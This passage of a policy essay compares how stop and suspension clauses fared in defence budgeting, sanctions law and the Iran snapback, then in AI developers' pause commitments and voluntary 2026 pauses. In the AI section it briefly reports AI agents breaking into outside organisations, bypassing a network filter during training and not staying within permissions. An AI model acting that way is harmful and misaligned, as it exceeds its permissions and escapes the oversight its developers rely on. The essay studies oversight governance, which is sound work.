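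When the Pentagon certifies a programme, it has to find the root cause of the overrun, restructure the programme and withdraw the programme's last formal approval. It then needs a new approval before it can take most contract actions freely. The programme can continue, but on worse terms, as with the loan waivers that came with higher interest rates.

The Sentinel, a nuclear missile meant to replace the 1970s Minuteman III, is the largest current example. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost per missile had risen by at least 37%, from $118 million to $162 million. The Pentagon certified the programme that July, estimating that a modified version would cost $141 billion in total, but withdrew the missile's approval for full development. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Air Force then decided to build new silos instead of reusing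 old ones and gave the Army Corps of Engineers some of the construction work that the main contractor had been managing. These changes were substantive, but GAO still wanted other corrections, including a single master schedule for the whole project.

Work on the missile hardly paused. In September 2026 the Air Force finished assembling a full-size inert missile on a test pad, with a first flight planned for 2027, while the restructured programme was still waiting for its new approval. Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* reported that the approval might come in December. The general in charge was comfortable with the trend in costs but told reporters, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now" (Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026)). The law's presumption of termination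 had a substantial effect, since it led to a redesign and delayed the paperwork by more than two years, but it fell far short of halting the programme.

### Sanctions with no way out

Congress had tried to give the President less discretion in the Glenn Amendment. Under its 1994 version, a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device would lose most American aid, arms sales, government credit and bank loans to its government. The President could delay the sanctions briefly, but waiving them required a new act of Congress.

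India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on the 13th. He telephoned Pakistan's prime minister repeatedly to urge restraint and offered inducements, but Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and Clinton imposed sanctions on it too. The clause worked as written both times. Each government had announced its underground tests, so it was clear that the clause applied, and nobody had the power to waive the sanctions.

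The sanctions then lasted 62 days before Congress began to weaken them. American wheat farmers depended on government credit to sell to Pakistan, so on 14 July Clinton signed a law that exempted credit for farm exports. On 21 October, just over five months after India's first test, Congress gave him power to waive most of the other sanctions for a year. A law of October 1999 broadened the waiver power and made it indefinite. In September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, President Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries, including those under the Pressler Amendment.

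The no-waiver rule had therefore lasted four years without being triggered and about five months after it was. This history fits Rosendorff and Milner's argument about trade agreements that a commitment with no exit is likely to break, or to acquire an exit, under pressure. The lack of a waiver still had some effect, because Clinton needed both houses of Congress to agree before he could relax anything. That took time and happened in public, and the arms embargo stayed in place for more than three years.

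Neither country was deterred, because even a certain penalty can be too small to outweigh the gain from a breach. Both governments saw a nuclear weapon as a matter of national survival or standing, so that gain was enormous, and India in particular could live without American aid.

### The coup that nobody named

Congress has put a coup clause in its yearly foreign aid laws since the 1980s. If a military coup removes a country's elected leader, the clause bars most aid to that country's government until an elected government takes office. In 2013 the clause contained no waiver.

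On 3 July 2013 the head of Egypt's army announced on television that it had removed Mohamed Morsi, who had been elected president the year before. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and the United States valued Egypt's peace treaty with Israel and its control of the Suez Canal. Later that month the Obama administration told Congress that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and that it would not do so.

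This reading was defensible because the clause described an event and a consequence but set no deadline for a determination and made nobody responsible for one. The equivalent in the invented contract would be the Auditor watching the contractor use the Model and then declining to write a report. The administration left the question open, and the clause allowed the money to continue in the meantime. It therefore did not have to claim that Morsi's removal was lawful or take public responsibility for an exception.

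In October 2013 the administration held back some aid to Egypt, namely fighter aircraft, tank kits, missiles and some cash, and it did not release most of the equipment until March 2015. Because it presented this as a policy choice, it could decide what to hold back and for how long. In January 2014 Congress passed a law that allowed aid to Egypt despite the coup clause if the Secretary of State made certain certifications.

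Congress added a general waiver to the coup clause in late 2022. In October 2023, eleven weeks after soldiers overthrew Niger's president, the State Department formally determined that a coup had taken place. This is what one would expect if a waiver makes officials more willing to admit that a trigger has occurred, as Anthropic argued when it softened its own pause rule. But the State Department had also applied the clause after coups in Thailand in 2014 and Myanmar in 2021, before the waiver existed. A simpler explanation for Egypt is that far more was at stake there.

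### Iran and the reversed default

Each of these laws gave somebody an interest in not acting. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that inaction would bring the penalty back. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted in July 2015, therefore has the Council vote on keeping the sanctions off rather than on restoring them.

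The snapback procedure runs as follows:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. If no member proposes a resolution within ten days to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council must vote within 30 days of the notification.
4. Unless the Council adopts the resolution, all the old sanctions apply again once the 30 days are over.

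A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Any of the five can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing a resolution to continue the relief, and no other member can block their return. The participating state also decides whether the breach is significant, without needing an auditor or court to agree. The snapback power was set to expire in October 2025, along with the resolution that created it.

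The United States was the first to try to use the procedure, on 20 August 2020. It had left the deal in May 2018, so the obvious objection was that it was no longer a participant. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the American government replied that the resolution listed "the United States" as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not alter a right under the resolution. This argument has some support in the resolution's text, which contains no rule for removing a name from the list.

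All fifteen Council members except the United States and the Dominican Republic opposed the American claim. The Council's president said he could take no further action without a consensus, and no vote took place. The United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government acted as if they had not, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The procedure protected the return of sanctions from a veto, but it depended on other states accepting that a state had validly started it.

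Britain, France and Germany did not have this problem, because they had stayed in the deal. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the American exit, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%. The three governments sent their notification on 28 August 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay* (2025), about seven weeks before the power expired. By not sending it for six years, they had in effect waived the breach. The reversed default meant that inaction could no longer block a suspension once the process had begun, but the governments could still avoid beginning it. The approaching deadline seems to have prompted them to act, since they would have lost the threat if they had waited any longer.

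They also used the 30 days to bargain, offering to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Early in September Iran agreed on practical arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose access it had restricted after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites in June. The three governments judged this too little.

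On 19 September the Council rejected a draft from its president, South Korea, that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reported four votes in favour, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a second attempt to extend the relief and allow more time for diplomacy failed by the same margin (United Nations, 2025). The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

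Neither vote required a veto, because the relief fell five votes short. The reversed default still decided the outcome, because under the Council's ordinary procedure somebody would have had to propose new sanctions. Even if all nine states that voted against relief had supported them, which is exactly the number needed to pass a resolution, Russia and China would have vetoed it.

Russia, China and Iran denied that the sanctions had legally returned. One argument, which appears in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), is that the process starts when a state refers another's failure to the deal's own dispute procedure. Critics held that the Europeans had skipped or misused that step. In October the three countries declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule and that this had taken the matter off the Council's agenda. The European Union had restored its own sanctions within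 two days of the snapback. The trigger therefore worked for governments that accepted it, but two permanent members that trade with Iran did not consider themselves bound. A clause can set the legal default, but its enforcement still depends on people to inspect ships and freeze accounts.

The snapback had lost much of its deterrent effect by the time Iran broke the limits. The threat of UN sanctions deters a country most when it has sanctions relief to lose, and the United States had already taken away most of Iran's.

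American sanctions on Iran were written into statutes, and the President lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal by signing waivers that lasted 120 or 180 days, depending on the law. If he stopped signing, the sanctions came back. President Trump renewed the waivers in January 2018 but said he would not do so again unless the deal was changed, and on 8 May he declined to renew them. The sanctions resumed in stages by November without a vote, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

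The two mechanisms protect against different failures. Under the snapback, a participant has to allege a breach and other governments get 30 days to respond, but no single opponent can protect the party in breach. The American waivers let one person end the relief for any reason. That makes a threat to end it highly credible but weakens the promise that it will continue if the other side complies, and Iran had little reason to keep complying once the relief was gone. The Section 907 waivers were the same device with a willing signatory, so how strict a short-lived waiver is depends on the person who renews it.

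### Breaches that never happened

Deterrence is hard to see in these histories. In December 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test in India, American diplomats pressed the government to stop, and India did not test until 1998. Historians disagree about how much the threat of sanctions contributed. If it did contribute, the Glenn Amendment had a success that a list of its applications would not include. The public knows about the episode mainly because of a leak, and a government deterred before it began to dig a test shaft would have left no trace.

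The political scientist Nicholas Miller made this argument about nuclear sanctions in general in 2014. He found that once the United States had adopted a credible policy of cutting off proliferators in the 1970s, countries that depended heavily on it became less likely to start weapons programmes. Most of the states that Washington punished had either started earlier or depended on it less, so they were the hardest to influence. On this account, sanctions look like failures because the threat had already deterred the countries most likely to respond to it. The argument is a persuasive warning against judging sanctions by Pakistan and India alone, though alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among other things, also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons.

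Nunn-McCurdy is better documented because GAO also counted the programmes that could have breached. Of the 134 such programmes from 1997 to 2009, 87 never did. Some of their managers may have controlled costs because they feared a breach, while others may have padded their first estimates or run simple programmes. The counts don't show which of these kept a programme from breaching.

The record is also biased in the other direction. Egypt in 2013 is the standard example of the coup clause because the United States refused to apply it, while cases in which it was applied to smaller countries get far less attention. Someone who knew only the famous cases would overestimate how often officials evade these laws. Someone who looked only at the many countries that have had no coup would probably overestimate how well the laws deter coups. Case histories are much more useful for learning how a clause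 can fail than for estimating how often it will.

In the table, a rule counts as triggered when the facts fitted its description, whether or not an official said so.

| Rule | Trigger | Waiver holder | Times triggered | Times applied | Route of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 907, Azerbaijan | No finding that Azerbaijan is ending its blockades and use of force | The President since 2002, often through the State Department | Continuously since 1992 | Until 2002, and again from 2023–24 to August 2025 | Yearly waivers; exempt kinds of aid |
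| Pressler Amendment, Pakistan | No yearly certificate that Pakistan lacks a nuclear device | None at first; the President from 1998 | Once by lack of a certificate, in 1990, after five certificates | Once, with exemptions from the mid-1990s | A narrow reading of "possess" |
| Nunn-McCurdy Act | Unit cost 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original | The Secretary of Defense, by certification | About 53 critical breaches, 1997–2015 | 4 clear terminations, about 8% | Certification; revised estimates until 2006; changed orders |
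| Glenn Amendment | A nuclear test | None at first; the President from October 1998 | 2, in 1998 | 2 | New laws within 62 days and about five months |
| Coup clause, Egypt only | The military removes an elected leader | None in 2013 | 1 | 0, though the US chose to withhold some aid | No determination |
| Snapback, Resolution 2231 | A participant's notice of significant non-performance | The Security Council, subject to veto | 2 notices, in 2020 and 2025 | 1, in 2025, with its legal effect disputed | No notice for six years; denial that a notice was valid |
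| US waivers of Iran sanctions | The President does not renew | The President | 1, in May 2018 | 1 | Renewal every 120 or 180 days |

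## What happened when AI developers' stop conditions came due

An AI developer that promises to stop under certain conditions usually decides whether those conditions have been met and can also change the promise. The Pentagon certifies its own weapons programmes too, but under a law that only Congress can change. Anthropic made a promise to stop in September 2023 and removed it in February 2026. In between, its models came close to at least two thresholds that could have led to a pause. OpenAI's promise had its first serious test in August 2026, when the company could no longer rule out that a model called GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest danger level in its framework.

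Neither promise led to the full halt it describes, but in 2026 both companies stopped several kinds of work when no rule required them to.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. The models of 2023 were at level 2. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, would be at level 3 and need stronger security and better controls on misuse. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet follow the safety procedures for them.

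Anthropic promised to test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. In its announcement, the company said that its policy "implicitly" required a temporary pause if safety work fell behind, which gave it a reason to solve safety problems so that it could keep scaling. On this view, the policy would work best if Anthropic always finished the safeguards in time and so never had to pause.

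The first version also had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

Version 2, which took effect in October 2024, made the exception much broader. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Suppose that a large American competitor was about to release a model that could help with biological weapons, with weaker security than Anthropic's policy required. Under the first version, Anthropic would still have had to meet its own standard, because the exception was for a rogue actor on the verge of destroying the world. Under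 the second, Anthropic could have lowered the standard, as long as it made a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

Anthropic put the new clause in a footnote to version 2 of its policy. The executive summary at the top of the document called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and many readers evidently remembered that promise better than the footnote.

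Version 2 also changed some of the policy's procedures. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and judged that this and its other lapses had posed minimal risk. The new policy allowed six months between routine tests instead of three. It also let Anthropic respond to a missed safeguard with interim measures that gave similar protection. The old policy had been less flexible in one such case, where a model already in use turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would then stop offering the model to new customers while it looked for serious risks. A commentary on the change, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, described the new approach as slightly worse.

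### Claude Opus 4 and the level 3 safeguards

The promise came closest to being triggered in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but could not rule it out. It released Opus 4 on 22 May with level 3 safeguards as a precaution.

This is a reasonable example of the policy working as intended. Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason to add protections, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, has emphasised how much work they took. A company that expects to be held to a standard in a year has a reason to start building early. Outsiders can't tell how much of the work Anthropic would have done without the policy, but it's hard to believe it would have done all of it.

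But Anthropic had also changed the standard shortly before having to meet it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, mostly concerned thresholds further ahead. It split the AI research threshold in two, separating models that could do an entry-level researcher's work from models that could dramatically speed up the whole field. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) followed on 14 May, eight days before the release. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that level 3 security had to stop, such as employees who already had access to the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model).

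There is a decent case for the change, because protecting the weights from people who need to work with them is very difficult, and most of the threats that level 3 was meant to address come from criminals and other outsiders. The timing still looks bad. If Anthropic's security could not have stopped such an insider on 22 May, version 2.1 would have required a delay or some equivalent interim protection. Version 2.2 required neither, so Anthropic did not need a waiver, just as the Developer in the invented contract didn't need one after redefining "vetted staff".

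The release on 22 May is weaker evidence about how much the rule constrained Anthropic than it first appears, because the company met a requirement it had just made easier. The revision doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard.

### The removal of the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also removed Anthropic's duty to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The company now recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument at a higher threshold. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights also became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic remained committed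 to the level 3 protections regardless of what its competitors did.

Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had hesitantly concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower research threshold. So the company removed the promise at about the time keeping it might have become difficult.

Karnofsky gave the same two reasons as the company, the disadvantage of stopping alone and the incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. That incentive might leave the public with a misleading picture of the models' capabilities, which would be a bad result for a safety policy even if no model did any harm.

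He also argued that he had never expected to rely mainly on voluntary pauses. In his account, policies like Anthropic's were supposed to build agreement about when developers ought to stop, which governments would then turn into regulation. His earlier writing on if-then commitments had suggested escape clauses for developers whose competitors didn't follow the same rules. Political support for slowing AI turned out to be much weaker than he had hoped, so version 3 relies more on telling the public about risks. He had always thought of the first policy as a draft of something very new that might change beyond recognition.

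Critics were not persuaded. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had encouraged him to hold the company to it. He argued that if the duty had depended on competitors all along, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. He added that what really mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, a condition the policy never listed. If they didn't, they would change the policy, and a promise that its maker can rewrite at any time is not a commitment. Hobbes similarly argued that a sovereign who can repeal the laws is not bound by them.

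Others accepted that Anthropic would revise its policy, but had expected it to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, not to drop the idea that it would stop if the danger passed a certain level. They saw this idea as the point of the policy, and said some people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom.

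The critics also objected that he described political support as something Anthropic couldn't influence. A frontier developer can affect what governments think is possible. If it says a pause is unrealistic, it makes one less likely, and can then cite the lack of support as a reason not to promise one.

Both sides have a point, and they are partly arguing about different things. Karnofsky is right that the policy could change and contained an escape clause from the beginning. But readers can't tell from an amendment procedure that the central promise may disappear, and a footnote is a poor way to correct an impression that the summary creates. The original promise probably did have some force, because removing it damaged Anthropic's reputation among the people most likely to have relied on it.

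Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3 and ended with a more positive one. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that it was adding very little risk, even when that wasn't true. The third option was to drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow in practice.

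They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, so it is "grading its own homework".

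The second of the three options, an exit for models that add little to existing risk, can distort a company's judgement as badly as the strict pause rule it softens. The strict rule tempts a developer to say that its model is not dangerous, while the exit tempts it to say that everyone else's model is just as dangerous. Removing the promise to pause takes away both temptations, but then a finding of danger no longer commits the developer to pause.

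### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept its stop rule, which came due less than six months later. Under its April 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and would rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named Astra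 as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations, and it planned to extend access to paying customers soon afterwards. It kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Whether OpenAI applied its rule depends on when you think the rule took effect. If it took effect on 7 August, OpenAI applied a narrower version of it. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt "further development", but it halted only the work that fell short of its new controls, so a team that met them could apparently carry on.

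If the rule took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI formally placed Astra at Critical, the condition for ending the halt may have been met that same day. The framework requires specified safeguards, and OpenAI had by then spent more than three weeks strengthening its controls. It would be unfair to call this a waiver, because the rule is meant to make OpenAI build safeguards and the company did build some.

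The second reading fits the wording better, but under it the rule has little effect. A developer can suspect that a model is Critical, work on safeguards for as long as it likes, and make the determination when it is ready to release. The order of events would be the same whether the company was being careful or putting off an awkward finding. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know the results of OpenAI's tests in July and early August, who saw them, and what work continued in the meantime.

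The planned rewrite of the rule makes the case harder to judge. OpenAI announced it after the doubts about Astra had become public and before the designation. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI loosened the old rule for Astra, since the old text would have allowed the release if the safeguards were good enough. But a company that applies a rule while drafting its replacement knows that any strict reading will soon be out of date, and critics have a weaker basis for holding the company to the rule.

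The "cannot rule out" standard was useful here, as it had been for Claude Opus 4, because it let each company add protections before settling a difficult scientific question. A rule that applied as soon as a company could not rule out the risk, instead of after a formal finding, would have been harder to postpone, but it would also have stopped more models that turned out to be harmless.

### What OpenAI stopped without a rule

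Most of the pauses in 2026 were not required by an automatic suspension clause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Its framework set thresholds for model capabilities but had no rule requiring OpenAI to stop the next training run after an escape during testing.

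A second round came in September. OpenAI traces it to the 20th, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a term it defined broadly. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) followed this account, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

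OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates this to 28 September and says OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it needed to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

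The framework would have been poorly suited to this decision. GPT-6.1 could have been no better at hacking than the model OpenAI had just released and still have been more likely to do things nobody had asked for. A rule based only on ability would treat the two models alike. OpenAI's executives could respond to the actual problem, which is the best argument for leaving such decisions to them.

### What Anthropic paused in November

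On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays in one essay, and news outlets disagreed about what he had announced. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company was delaying a model's public release to gain six weeks for safeguards. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) refers to a release in its headline but a training run in its text. Scripps News led with the pause on general releases, while an Associated Press report carried by WPXI was about training.

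There were in fact four separate measures:

1. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It called this a delay of at least six weeks and may extend it.
2. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect and block dangerous requests.
3. It delayed the full use of one frontier model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
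4. It will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable.

Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* most clearly distinguishes the pretraining delay from the pause on releases. The six weeks apply only to the pretraining delay, while the pause on releases has no end date because it depends on the classifiers.

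Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the pretraining delay. Anthropic used the time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It moved dozens of technical staff from model-building to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and staff can use a new model for safety work as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use.

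The 14-day wait looks most like an automatic clause. It starts when Anthropic finishes a model, bars use of the model for capabilities research by default, and ends automatically. But nobody outside Anthropic can enforce it. Anthropic also decides which models count, and a fair amount of research could plausibly be called either safety or capabilities work. And because the wait ends automatically, if staff found something alarming on day 13, they would need a new decision to keep the model out of capabilities research on day 15.

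The table compares the main stops. "None" means that no published rule required the company to stop.

| What stopped | Prior trigger | Who decided | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work outside the new controls, from 7 August | Possible Critical capability, not yet a formal finding | OpenAI | Until the work complied | Strengthened controls |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare models for release, August | None | OpenAI | Two weeks | OpenAI's judgement |
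| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | None | OpenAI | Until 28 August | OpenAI's judgement |
| OpenAI: work involving tools with its most capable models, September | None, but it followed an agent's escape | OpenAI | Open-ended | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None | OpenAI | Open-ended | OpenAI's judgement |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | None | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Satisfaction with safety and security progress |
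| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | None | Anthropic | Open-ended | Better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model | None | Anthropic | While testing continued | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic: capabilities research with each new frontier model | The end of the model's training | Anthropic | 14 days | The calendar |

The list is not complete. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, that delay was longer than any stop of known length in the table. In August Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, a month after disclosing that Claude had broken into three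 organisations.

### How much a six-week delay slows

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated it with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that favours a much longer slowdown. In the median result, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic still makes up most of the 42 days because its researchers keep improving their methods while they wait and can use the improvements when training begins.

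In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect, provided Anthropic keeps it up. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These delays accumulate because the wait applies to each new AI model. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on all developers. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

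These are medians from wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. The comparison between the measures is more useful than any one number. A stop that sounds long can have little effect if people can do most of the same work in other ways. The pretraining delay could still be useful, since its stated purpose was to secure the weights and improve alignment, and six weeks with many more people working on both could help a lot.

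### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about these stops comes from the companies that made them. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. The same post says the delay was already public by 30 November. Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights.

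The earlier disclosure in the prospectus makes the delay easier to believe. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to invent the delay. But the prospectus can't show why the delay was six weeks instead of six months, whether a chip shortage would have caused part of it anyway, or what Anthropic will count as satisfactory progress in January.

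The share price is a poor guide to what the delay cost. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The company had also continued to sell new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updates to its two top models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Investors can accept a delay to a model customers have never seen more easily than the loss of a product customers already pay for.

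CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given the testing organisations METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with that access could confirm when training started and whether a team used a new model during the 14-day wait. However, the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers have not delivered the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

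METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that AI itself was much of the reason. The finding resembles a formal trigger in Anthropic's current policy, the doubling test, but differs from it because METR looked at one type of task and compared it with the previous year. A company and an outside auditor might draw different conclusions from such evidence, and Anthropic decides whether the test has been met.

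Amodei also made a much broader promise in the essay, writing that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no exception for competitors, but it takes effect only if the people who would have to stop change their minds. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. A company with a strong commercial reason to believe its product is safe could go on believing it for a long time.

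### Did discretion work better than rules?

By a simple count, AI developers have stopped far more often by choice than under a rule. The rules came close to applying three times, with Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Astra, and led to only one stop, which was partial. In 2026, the companies chose to stop about ten times without a rule requiring it.

The count of stops is misleading because nobody knows how many times developers chose not to stop. They publish the pauses they make, but have no reason to publish the ones they considered and rejected. Executives can also stop a project at any time, while a rule matters only when its trigger is near. Suppose a developer makes 60 important decisions in a year about whether to train, test or release something. It stops by choice in six cases, and a formal rule comes up in three cases and causes one stop. Discretion produced six times as many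 stops as the rule, but it led to a stop in only 10% of the cases where it could have, compared with 33% for the rule.

Timing also complicates the comparison, because Anthropic's pause commitment covered a period when models were weaker and fewer of them did alarming things. Anthropic paused more after dropping the rule, but OpenAI kept its rule and also paused far more in 2026. The run of incidents that summer and the public attention that followed are a likelier explanation for both increases than Anthropic no longer fearing what a pause would commit it to.

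The two approaches also worked together. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August were partly discretionary, but the company probably would not have announced them in those terms if its framework had not contained a Critical level. Similarly, Anthropic's rule never stopped anything, but it probably made the company work on level 3 safeguards earlier or more thoroughly than it otherwise would have. A count of pauses does not capture this effect.

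Discretion seems to have an advantage with problems that nobody wrote a trigger for. No framework had a clause about an agent asking an outside chatbot for help, but executives could see that it was worrying and act within days. A company that waited for a capability threshold would have carried on. A rule could cover some of these cases by making the incident itself the trigger, so that any escape from a test environment stopped similar work until somebody found the cause. It would still miss kinds of incidents that nobody had anticipated.

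Discretion has so far been tested only in fairly favourable conditions. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, and its competitors were also under pressure to slow down. OpenAI's biggest pauses followed embarrassing public incidents. Neither company has yet had to decide whether to stop for six months, without an incident, while a close competitor carried on. A rule is supposed to help most in that situation, which Anthropic also cited when it removed its own rule.

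Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. In his essay, he asks for a law that would block developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The law would be close to the promise that Anthropic removed in February, but it would bind every American developer, and Anthropic could not rewrite it. According to CyberScoop, he suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause was warranted. This is consistent with Karnofsky's argument that the problem was a developer stopping alone.

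A law would take the waiver away from the developer, but it would not settle who can recognise a dangerous model. An official facing unclear test results could still hesitate to make that judgement. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block training and release, but expects disputed judgement calls to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. For now, he would prefer to limit how much computing power developers can use for AI research, because computing power is easier to measure than danger.

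## Cut-offs and renewals in access to chips, computing power and models

The United States already controls who may buy much of the world's best computing power, because its export rules cover the most advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sales need a licence. Some of its recent decisions expire on a fixed date, and the restriction then returns unless someone acts, as with the yearly waivers in the aid laws.

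AI companies also cut each other off from models and data centres, usually under contracts that leave the choice to the supplier.

### G42's expiry date

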